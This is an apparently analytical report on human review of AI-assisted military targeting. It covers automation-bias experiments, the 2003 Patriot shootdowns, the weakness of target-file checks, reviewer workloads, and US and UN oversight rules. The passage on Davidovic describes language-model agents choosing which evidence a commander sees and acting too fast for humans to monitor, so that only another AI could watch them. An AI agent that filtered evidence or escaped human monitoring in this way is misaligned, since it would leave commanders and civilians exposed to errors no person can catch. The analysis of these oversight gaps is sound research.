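### Friend or enemy aircraft?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university.

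Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers made the recommendation right or wrong at random, and described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in training.

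Wrong advice misled the cadets less often than it misled the public. When the AI was wrong about one of the easier pictures, where a careful person could work out the answer, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 percent of the time, compared with about 18 percent for the public. Both figures are adjusted for differences such as knowledge of AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in training, while the public group hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to the cadets.

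The results on under-trust are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues classify 44 percent of the cadets' trials and 45 percent of the public's as rejections of correct AI advice. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets saw five easy pictures each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there were about 524 trials with advice, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore probably includes trials in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer, and people who kept that answer weren't rejecting the AI's advice. The same problem would make the study's unadjusted rates of over-trust, 3.9 percent for cadets and 9 percent for the public, too low.

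West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may have helped them, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training made the difference. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots were common. The cadets also got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. Some members of the public may not have been trying very hard, and a statistical adjustment can't fully correct for that.

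The public group came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults. People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. They changed their answers after AI advice 25 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think the middle group knows enough to feel confident about AI but not enough to recognize its limits. The differences are modest, though, and changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was correct.

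### Simulated drone strikes

People deferred to a machine far more often when they could not check it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight pictures of places for about two-thirds of a second each. Every picture was marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot said that it could be wrong, and its answers were random.

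| | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people changed their minds in 65 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its opinion as text, and in 68 percent with a talking humanoid. When the robot agreed with them, people became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, even though its answers were random.

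The participants who deferred to the robot were not necessarily foolish, since they had been only about 50 percent confident to begin with. They never learned which answers were right, so they couldn't easily discover that the robot was guessing, and in the online experiment they rated it as better at the task than themselves. Following a machine is sensible if it is more accurate than you are and you have no other information, but these participants were wrong to assume, without any evidence, that the robot was competent.

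Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble military target identification. An analyst can usually look at a picture again, but someone reviewing a target from a short summary may depend on the machine nearly as much as these participants did.

### When people distrust the machine

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross ran two more realistic experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica they had built of a real military targeting system. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the expected harm to civilians was high. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

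This finding challenges the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever the software suggests. But soldiers can be reluctant to approve suggestions without being good at checking them. Someone who rejects one in five at random, for example, catches errors only by luck. Shereshevsky himself urges caution about a single study.

AI advice made no detectable difference to officer cadets' decisions in an Australian experiment. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 cadets short video clips of a stranger near friendly troops. The stranger might be carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the cadets had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The cadets seem to have relied on what they saw more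 than on the labels, though with so few participants the experiment could have missed a small effect.

Higher-ranking officers say their trust depends on how well a system performs. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate imaginary AI systems whose features varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust rose from 0.59 for a moderately precise system to 0.70 for the most precise. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when people kept some control. These preferences are reasonable, but Lushenko measured what officers said about trust, not whether they would notice a wrong answer. Officers also need to know how precise a system is before they can decide how much to rely on it.

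People seem more suspicious of machines on moral questions than on factual ones. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, participants doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none of those advised by a robot described following it blindly. The Israeli personnel were likewise most reluctant when many civilians might be harmed. The people who deferred to Holbrook's robot, by contrast, were trying to remember a fact.

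If this pattern holds in war, reviewers may question a software recommendation about how many deaths are acceptable but accept one that identifies a building as a weapons store. The strikes on the Belgrade embassy and the Minab school began with factual errors of that kind, made by people rather than software.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defense crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

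In March, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the crew believed it was heading for them. They sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and the Tornado didn't reply. They fired, and both airmen died. In April, Patriot software classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and a crew shot it down, killing the pilot.

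The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado found that the battery crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on recognizing threats rather than spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

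Automation bias is only part of the explanation. The crew accepted a wrong classification, but the missing reply seemed to confirm it, and they had little other information. Horowitz and Kahn also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. A crew that follows such a practice is doing what its organization taught it, so telling individual operators to be more skeptical would not have solved the problem.

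Rejecting a machine's output can be just as deadly. In 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

### What changes how well people check

The experiments differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate a cause. But people who could examine the evidence themselves generally deferred less.

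| Experiment | What participants could check | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Dobos and colleagues | Live-action video of the person | Labels made no detectable difference |
| Kahn and colleagues, easy pictures | The aircraft's shape against a guide | Wrong AI advice misled 8% of cadets' answers and 18% of the public's |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Only their own memory | Gave way in 58% and 67% of disagreements |

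The second-to-last row covers all wrong advice and the last row covers only disagreements, but this slight difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

**Time and workload.** None of these experiments tested time pressure by itself. In the nine-country study, people changed their answers 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but more of the aircraft was also hidden in those rounds. Horowitz and Kahn consider it well established in other fields that time pressure and difficult tasks make people rely more on machines. Extra time would have helped the Patriot crew because the radar track was about to change. Holbrook's participants already had unlimited time, and more of it would not have helped because they had no new information to examine.

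People can find it harder to catch a machine's errors when the machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Suppose software classifies 99 percent of 10,000 objects correctly and a human reviewer, working independently, gets 90 percent right. The software makes 100 errors, and the reviewer disagrees with it on 90 of them. But the reviewer also wrongly disagrees with 990 of the software's correct answers. The reviewer is therefore right in only 90 of 1,080 disagreements, or about 8 percent. A reviewer who notices this will learn to defer to the software, which will usually be the correct choice, but will then miss the errors the review was meant to catch. Reviewers can avoid this by treating a disagreement as a reason to look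 for more information, because an 8 percent chance that a target is civilian may be far too high for a strike.

**Explanations.** The extra detail in the Israeli experiments made participants less averse to the software. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), also reports "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations. Greater acceptance helps only when the recommendation is right. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation is most useful when it gives the reviewer something to check. At Minab, for example, a note that the photograph was seven years old would have been more helpful than a confidence score.

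**Training.** West Point's results are encouraging, but they don't show how much was due to AI lessons rather than military training, ability or effort. The nine-country study suggests that a brief introduction to AI could be counterproductive if it leaves people overconfident, but it compared different people at one time and didn't follow anyone through a course. A more specific lesson from the Tornado inquiry is that crews need practice with false alarms as well as real threats.

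In the aircraft and robot experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, but Maven's operators see a box already drawn around a suspected object. Seeing the box first might make them less likely to form an independent view, though none of these experiments compared the two orders. Judging first isn't enough by itself, since most of Holbrook's participants abandoned their first answer when the robot disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive advice, and cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which similar methods reduced over-trust.

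### Would trained teams do better in war?

Trained teams have advantages that most participants in these experiments lacked. They know their equipment, can ask colleagues for more information and may have seen the software fail before. A second reviewer may also catch what the first one missed.

But other features of real work make checking harder. The aircraft and robot experiments lasted only ten or twelve rounds, and the machine was often wrong. An analyst may review suggestions for months and see few obvious errors, which is when attention is most likely to slip. Commanders may also want more targets, and colleagues may assume that someone else has checked. The reported 20-second reviews of Lavender's suggestions would be an extreme case, although Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong.

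The experiments also leave out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a machine gave no warning. The aircraft study couldn't measure these errors because participants who received no recommendation had no chance to revise their answer. Staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence would have been vulnerable to this kind of error. Skepticism toward the software's suggestions would not have helped them, because the error occurs when the software suggests nothing.

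None of these percentages is therefore a reliable forecast for war. Of 100 wrong suggestions, a reviewer would let through about 8 at the cadets' rate and about 67 at the rate in Holbrook's online experiment. The true number for a targeting team could lie outside that range.

Trials with working personnel would be more informative. In July 2025, the US Air Force brought operational staff and software developers together in Las Vegas for two weeks to test battle management tools, according to TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Such a trial could measure directly how well operators check recommendations if the organizers inserted known errors and counted how many the operators caught and how many correct suggestions they rejected.

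## Which human checks does automation weaken first?

Automation will probably weaken target development and vetting before it weakens a commander's final approval. People mostly check a target's facts in those early steps, and software is taking over much of the work there. Final approval looks safer because military leaders keep promising that a person will make the decision. But that promise does little to protect the earlier steps, which produce the target file the approver relies on.

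No armed force has published how many mistakes its reviewers caught before and after it adopted AI. The case for this order therefore depends on what makes a check easy to weaken and on how each checkpoint performed in publicly known strikes. A check weakens when reviewers can still stop a strike but become less likely to notice a reason to do so.

### What makes a check exposed

Five features make a check more exposed:

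- It is optional. Staff who are short of time drop work that no rule requires.
- It is hard to verify. A signature shows that someone approved a file, but not whether they opened the photographs.
- Its workload grows with the number of targets. Software can suggest ten times as many targets without supplying ten times as many reviewers.
- Reviewers get little feedback. If they never learn that they passed a bad target, they have no reason to work differently.
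- It depends on the same data as the software. Someone who consults the database that the software used will probably repeat its mistake.

In the table, "yes" counts as one point and "partly" as half a point. The scores are judgments, and someone else could reasonably set several of them half a point higher or lower.

| Checkpoint | Optional | Hard to verify | Grows with volume | Little feedback | Same data | Score |
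|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target development (file quality control) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Vetting | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | 4 |
| Validation | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.5 |
| Battle damage assessment | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | 3.5 |
| Legal review | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | 3 |
| Priority list approval | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | 3 |
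| Collateral damage estimate | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | 2.5 |
| Change on the day | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | 2.5 |
| Dynamic strike approval | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | 2 |
| No-strike check | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Sensitive target review | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | 2 |
| Identification during the attack | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | 1.5 |
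| Targeting guidance | No | No | No | Partly | No | 0.5 |

Vetting ranks high among the checks that automation weakens first because a commander can skip it without breaking a rule. The agencies had too few analysts to vet every target even before AI. If the target list grows and the number of analysts doesn't, a smaller share of targets will get vetted.

Target development is compulsory, but an analyst who confirms a machine's detection leaves the same record whether or not they studied the image. Software also does the most at this stage. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) examined reports of Israel's systems and concluded that such software is increasingly involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets.

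Automation weakens target development and vetting before it weakens final approval of the priority list, because commanders rarely checked what was inside a building even before AI and so have less factual checking to lose. The best argument for putting final approval first is that one commander can't read a thousand files. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), and that concern is justified. However, dropping any one of the five criteria never puts final approval ahead of target development or vetting, although vetting only ties with it if optionality is dropped.

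Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* objects that people remain indispensable because analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the strike and commanders decide. That fairly describes who takes part, but it doesn't show how often any of them changes the outcome. All three can do their jobs while relying on the same faulty file.

Crews' checks are less vulnerable to automation because each crew handles few targets and has a fresh view of the scene. But a cruise missile has no crew, so choosing one removes that check. International talks have focused on autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without further human action. The Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2025) points out that these weapons act only in the execution phase, while decision-support systems are used in several phases. Rules written for autonomous weapons could therefore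 fail to cover the most vulnerable checks.

### Why three reviews may be worth only one

Suppose 50 of 1,000 targets are wrong and three reviewers check them in turn. If each reviewer uses separate information and catches 60 percent of the remaining errors, 20 errors remain after the first review, 8 after the second and about 3 after the third. If the second and third reviewers only reread the first reviewer's file, they catch none of the 20 errors the first reviewer missed.

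Now suppose that the first reviewer starts trusting the software and catches only 30 percent.

| Wrong targets left after three checks | First reviewer catches 60% | First reviewer catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Later reviewers use separate information | About 3 | About 6 |
| Later reviewers reread the same file | 20 | 35 |

A weaker first check lets through two or three more mistakes in the first system and 15 more in the second. This is the main reason to worry about target development, whose failures do the most damage because so many later checks start from its results.

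Real reviews fall between these extremes. A second reader can spot a typing error or a weak inference without any new information. But if the later reviewers look for new information on only one target in four, about 16 of the 20 errors still get through.

The percentages are invented, and every error in the model is equally easy to catch. In practice, the first reviewer probably catches the obvious errors and leaves harder ones for the later reviewers. The later reviewers would then catch a smaller share of errors than they do in the model, even if they worked independently.

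### How much time do reviewers have?

A review team could be the same size as the 20-person Maven team in the Army's exercises. If 20 reviewers are on duty around the clock and must review 1,000 targets in a day, they have about 29 minutes for each target (20 × 24 × 60 ÷ 1,000). This requires at least 40 people working 12-hour shifts. With only 20 people in total, they would have about 14 minutes for each target.

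Half an hour is long enough to compare a recent photograph with an old one, but not to investigate an enemy's supply network. If three people must check the target in turn, each has less than ten minutes.

Reviewers could spend less time on routine targets and more on doubtful ones. Spending five minutes on each of 900 routine targets would leave about four hours for each of the other 100. That works only if reviewers can tell which targets are doubtful, and neither the Belgrade file nor, apparently, the Minab file looked unusual to the people approving it.

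Reviewers may also have had more time per target than the strike rate suggests. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours against Iran. If the software generated them that day, the estimate of 29 minutes per target is realistic. If it mostly ranked files that analysts had built over years, which is more likely for fixed sites, reviewers had much longer. For example, if staff had prepared 900 of the targets before the war, the same team would have had nearly five hours for each new one. But the extra time helps only if someone uses it to recheck the files, and at Minab nobody did for years.

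The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in a sworn declaration that US forces had used AI to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the declaration was authentic. At that pace, the same team would have 58 minutes per target. Over the first 40 days of the war, the average was about 325 targets a day, which would give the team nearly an hour and a half for each. The later targets may still have received less scrutiny overall, because staff could not have prepared months ahead for a target they had found that week.

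Armed forces will be tempted to use the time software saves for more strikes instead of more checking. Admiral Cooper of Central Command said AI could turn work that took hours or days "into seconds". *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) suggests that staff could shorten the 72-hour process for planning each day's air missions without losing quality or human judgment. That may be true of matching aircraft to targets, but some corrections depend on information that arrives during those 72 hours, and faster software can't make it arrive sooner.

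### When software chooses the evidence

Most targeting software follows rules that people set in advance about what to flag and when to involve a person. An AI agent works more freely toward the goal it is given, planning its own steps, using other tools, checking the results and trying again.

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that agents built on language models would take over from people the work of starting lines of inquiry and interpreting the findings. (The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.) Suppose a commander asks an agent to find the truck carrying rockets from the warehouse by the port. The agent could decide on its own which drone to move. It could treat a radar reading of 45 miles per hour and a camera reading of 38 as coming from the same vehicle. It might accept a less certain match based on a stored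 record that tree shade had changed a truck's apparent color before. It would also decide when to ask a person for help.

By the time the commander sees the truck on a screen, the agent has made many small judgments about what counts as evidence. Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor whose police officer reports that the suspect was near the scene and owned the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor signs the charges, but an innocent person ends up in court because of how the officer selected the evidence. Davidovic concludes that a human sign-off is little more than "window-dressing" when an agent has combined the intelligence.

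One objection is that people exercise judgment when they design and test the agent. Davidovic replies that their intentions are too remote to explain why one truck was struck and another wasn't, especially if the agent rewrites its plan as it goes. Another objection is that people could monitor the agent while it works. Davidovic thinks the agent would work too fast for that, so another AI would have to monitor it. The human supervisor would then be judging whether the monitoring AI worked rather than whether the truck carried rockets.

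The prosecutor comparison is persuasive, but it applies equally well to the Belgrade bombing, where a human officer chose the evidence. Approvers have always depended on someone else's selection. An agent makes this worse if it selects differently each time, or if nobody can reconstruct why it left something out. But a prosecutor can also ask whether the suspect has an alibi. Similarly, an approver who has access to the original reports and time to read them contributes more than Davidovic acknowledges.

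The argument is also mostly a forecast. Davidovic acknowledges that nobody outside the military knows how far along such agents are, and that there is no public evidence of a language-model agent at the center of Lattice, the battle-management platform she uses as an example. But in its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon calls for agents that help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

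### Proportionality and the pull of a number

Identifying a target is a question of fact, but deciding whether the expected civilian harm is excessive also requires moral and legal judgment. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) argues that decision-support systems threaten this judgment because they present it as a calculation. The legal standard is what a reasonable commander would decide in the circumstances, which no formula can determine.

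Dorsey's main example is the casualty cutoff, a fixed number that can replace case-by-case judgment. Dorsey expects AI to reinforce the habit of relying on that number.

Dorsey also describes the risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Software produces a casualty estimate in phase 3 (capabilities analysis), and the commander decides in phase 4. Suppose the estimate for the warehouse is three, and a late report says that refugee families have moved into the sewing workshop next door. The report might justify an estimate of 30, but a commander who has been thinking about three may raise it only to six or seven. Dorsey warns too that very long target lists can put staff under so much time pressure that they skip steps meant to verify or validate targets.

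Dorsey recognizes that armed forces used casualty estimates and cutoffs long before they had this software. The estimate of zero at Hawija came from a method that people could work through by hand. AI could still make the problem worse by producing estimates faster and making them look more precise. But Dorsey's paper doesn't compare commanders with and without the software, and the experiments on military personnel suggest that people are more suspicious of machines when many civilians are at risk.

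Automation therefore seems to threaten the facts behind a proportionality judgment more than the judgment itself. Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace organization Project Ploughshares, worries about both. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan argues that judgment becomes procedural when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them.

### The slow loss of skill

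More time or more staff can fix overload, but neither helps much if the staff no longer know how to check a target. Dorsey warns that commanders who repeatedly follow AI recommendations may lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves. There is some evidence for this in medicine, where doctors in one study became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI support. No comparable study of targeting staff seems to be public.

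Analysts are probably at greater risk than commanders because software does more of their daily work. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026) describes that work as forming hypotheses, weighing competing interpretations, judging how confident to be and raising disagreements. A tidy machine-written summary can leave analysts no occasion to do any of these things. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Defense One that language models favor the most likely answer, and that this can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions. A school in a building that once belonged to a naval base is one such exception.

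In a training exercise described in War on the Rocks (2026), an analyst who still knew how to search footage without AI found a man the AI system had missed. The system was monitoring a hotel's surveillance cameras for the man, who left by a side exit with his head lowered and in a simple disguise. The system did not malfunction, but it found nothing it recognized, so it gave that camera a low priority and promoted others. When another sensor suggested that the man had left, the analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognized him by his slightly uneven walk.

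One exercise is weak evidence, and the analyst needed a tip from another sensor to know the search was worthwhile. But analysts need practice to keep this ability. Newcomers learn what an ordinary warehouse looks like by working through many dull files, and an armed force will want to automate those files first.

The Pentagon was already struggling to find targeting specialists in 2017, before it had any of this software, so AI is not the only cause. Some people who now rely on Maven may never have learned the older methods.

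### How AI could strengthen the same checks

The early checks are vulnerable to automation partly because they involve a lot of repetitive searching, which is also why software could improve them. Joseph Votel, the retired general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts to process it. Some of that information could have shown that a target was wrong. Careful human review can also be slow. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planners in 2015 sometimes waited more than 45 days for approval to strike a target in Syria, long enough for the intelligence to become outdated.

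Lewis and Ilachinski looked for tools that would address the causes of civilian harm they had found in real operations, and they recommended starting with four of these tools.

| What the software would do | Where it could help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compare new images with those behind the casualty estimate | Cars or laundry appear beside a supposedly empty building | Nobody has taken a recent image |
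| Watch the area around a target for people | A child walks into view while the crew is looking at a car | The camera can't see indoors |
| Notice that a tracked vehicle is no longer the same one | A truck enters a covered market and a similar one leaves | The two vehicles look identical |
| Recognize protected symbols, such as a red cross | A crew misses a symbol on a roof | The building has no such symbol, as at Kunduz |

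These are realistic uses of image recognition, and the Australian military has already run field experiments on symbol recognition. Lewis and Ilachinski analyzed the 2021 Kabul strike and thought several of the tools might have helped avert it. For example, a program monitoring the edge of the image could have flagged the child.

Checking public records may be even more useful for fixed targets. Every night, a program could compare each address in a target database with online maps, business directories and school websites. One person spending ten minutes per target would need about 167 hours to check 1,000 targets once. In Belgrade, a search for the Chinese embassy's current address would have exposed the mistake.

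Such a program would be most valuable where human reviewers all depend on one file. In the earlier model, 20 wrong targets remained among 970 after the first check. If a program used separate data, caught 60 percent of those errors and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the correct targets, it would flag 12 wrong targets and about 48 correct ones. Twenty reviewers working around the clock would then have eight hours for each of the 60 flagged targets. If they judged all 60 correctly, eight errors would remain.

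This benefit depends on the program using separate data and on people acting on its warnings. Software that reads only the no-strike list will miss whatever the list omits, and Palantir's engineers acknowledge that the list can be out of date. Customers who use their civilian-protection tool also decide how far around the target to search and how many times. If a headquarters uses the tool carefully, it could be a much better check than a tired analyst with a map, but staff in a hurry could search a small radius once and treat the result as proof that no civilians are nearby.

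Lauren Spink of the advocacy group CIVIC thinks AI could help armed forces harm fewer civilians, but told the magazine that there is a "tension" between its speed and the need to study who lives around a target. Commanders would have to use some of the time the software saves to study the targets it flags. Reports that commanders went ahead at Minab despite warnings about old intelligence suggest that they won't always do so.

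It is also uncertain whether armed forces will buy such tools. Lewis and Ilachinski wrote in 2022 that they had not seen any military choose equipment because it protects civilians. Armed forces bought precision bombs to hit the enemy more effectively. These bombs reduced some kinds of harm, but they don't protect civilians who are mistaken for fighters.

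## Where should oversight requirements be concentrated?

Armed forces would probably prevent the most mistakes in planned strikes by concentrating new requirements on target files, where the errors at Belgrade and Minab began. Urgent strikes often have no file, so they need someone who can raise a doubt and stop the attack instead. Most existing and proposed rules focus on weapons that choose their own targets or on the final decision to use force.

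### What the rules require now

The legal duties to verify a target and to cancel a mistaken attack apply whether a person or a program found the target. American policy adds Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose latest public version (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack.

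The directive mainly controls how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before forces receive them. Some defensive weapons are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment, such as incoming missiles.

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". In 2022, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected a colonel who made a similar claim about the previous version.

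The directive doesn't cover decision-support systems, because it excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this a critical gap. They argue that such software shapes decisions before the people who approve them get involved.

The directive's definitions widen the gap. Tan (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on who selects the target. An analyst who accepts a target suggested by software has arguably selected it, so the missile fired at that target would count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review, however briefly the analyst looked.

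The Pentagon also approved changes to its targeting doctrine in April 2026, but it did not announce them and has not released the text, according to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), which summarizes a June Bloomberg report. The new doctrine reportedly covers "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight.

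Wondrasek concludes that commanders will now monitor AI-initiated strikes instead of approving each one in advance. That may be right, but the quoted phrase doesn't prove it, since an "action" could mean firing, moving a drone or proposing a target. The Pentagon official told NOTUS that a person is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but outsiders can't tell which decisions that includes until the Pentagon publishes the doctrine.

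Directive 3000.09 is also due to change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and called for annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to be public. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for the use of AI.

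### What Congress and the UN are considering

Both houses of Congress have included provisions on military AI in their drafts of the annual defense bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version, approved in June, would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Its more specific provisions, which Liang (2026) lists in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system keep records of its "target selection data and logic".

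Those records could matter more than the phrase about judgment. After the 2024 strikes in Iraq and Syria, the Pentagon couldn't tell Airwars whether AI had helped find the target in a strike that killed a civilian. The Senate draft would also create a repository for system failures and near misses. Casualty files can't show which checkpoints work, but the military could begin to learn this if analysts reported the bad targets they caught.

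The draft makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that these systems work as intended, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A testing requirement will accomplish little if nobody has time to do the testing.

The House committee's version is less detailed but could apply earlier in the targeting cycle. It would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, and its supporters want limits on how software generates target lists, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called that a "big change". But Liang found that the House bill leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion, so its effect would depend on what the Pentagon wrote. In October, the Center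 for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill.

International talks have produced even less. Countries met in Geneva in November 2026 to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Decisions require consensus, so any country can block them. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the result to American and Russian opposition.

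Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not have prevented the Minab strike, because officials had put that target in a database and approved it.

The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) describes the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which was also partly about autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". It then labeled the company a supply-chain risk and signed a contract with OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Anthropic's limits would have stopped Claude from choosing and attacking a target on its own, but not from summarizing an outdated report that a commander then relied on.

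| Rule or proposal | Status in late 2026 | Main phase affected | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 of Additional Protocol I | In force for countries that ratified it | Phases 2 to 5 (target development to execution) | Verify targets, limit civilian harm, cancel mistaken attacks |
| Directive 3000.09 | In force, revision ordered | Phase 5 (execution), through weapon design | "Appropriate" human judgment, testing, senior review |
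| Revised US targeting doctrine | Approved, unpublished | The whole cycle | Unclear |
| Senate defense bill | Committee draft approved in June | Mostly phase 5, with records of earlier target selection | Human supervision, a way to intervene, reports of near misses |
| House defense bill | Committee draft approved in June | Could reach phases 2 to 4 | A revised directive, with details left to the Pentagon |
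| UN talks | Due to continue until 2028 | Phase 5 | Nothing binding yet |

### At the final decision, across the cycle or in the file?

Many American proposals concentrate oversight on the final decision to strike. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that the most important issue is whether people will keep making that decision. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon and later co-wrote the aircraft identification study with West Point cadets, told NOTUS that Congress should put the human's role in the decision into law. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the defense bill to keep people in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

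Requiring a person to approve a strike makes one identifiable person answerable for it, and investigators can check whether that person approved it. The approver may also have newer information than the people who built the target file. For a weapon that could otherwise choose and attack a target by itself, requiring approval may be the only way to keep a person involved.

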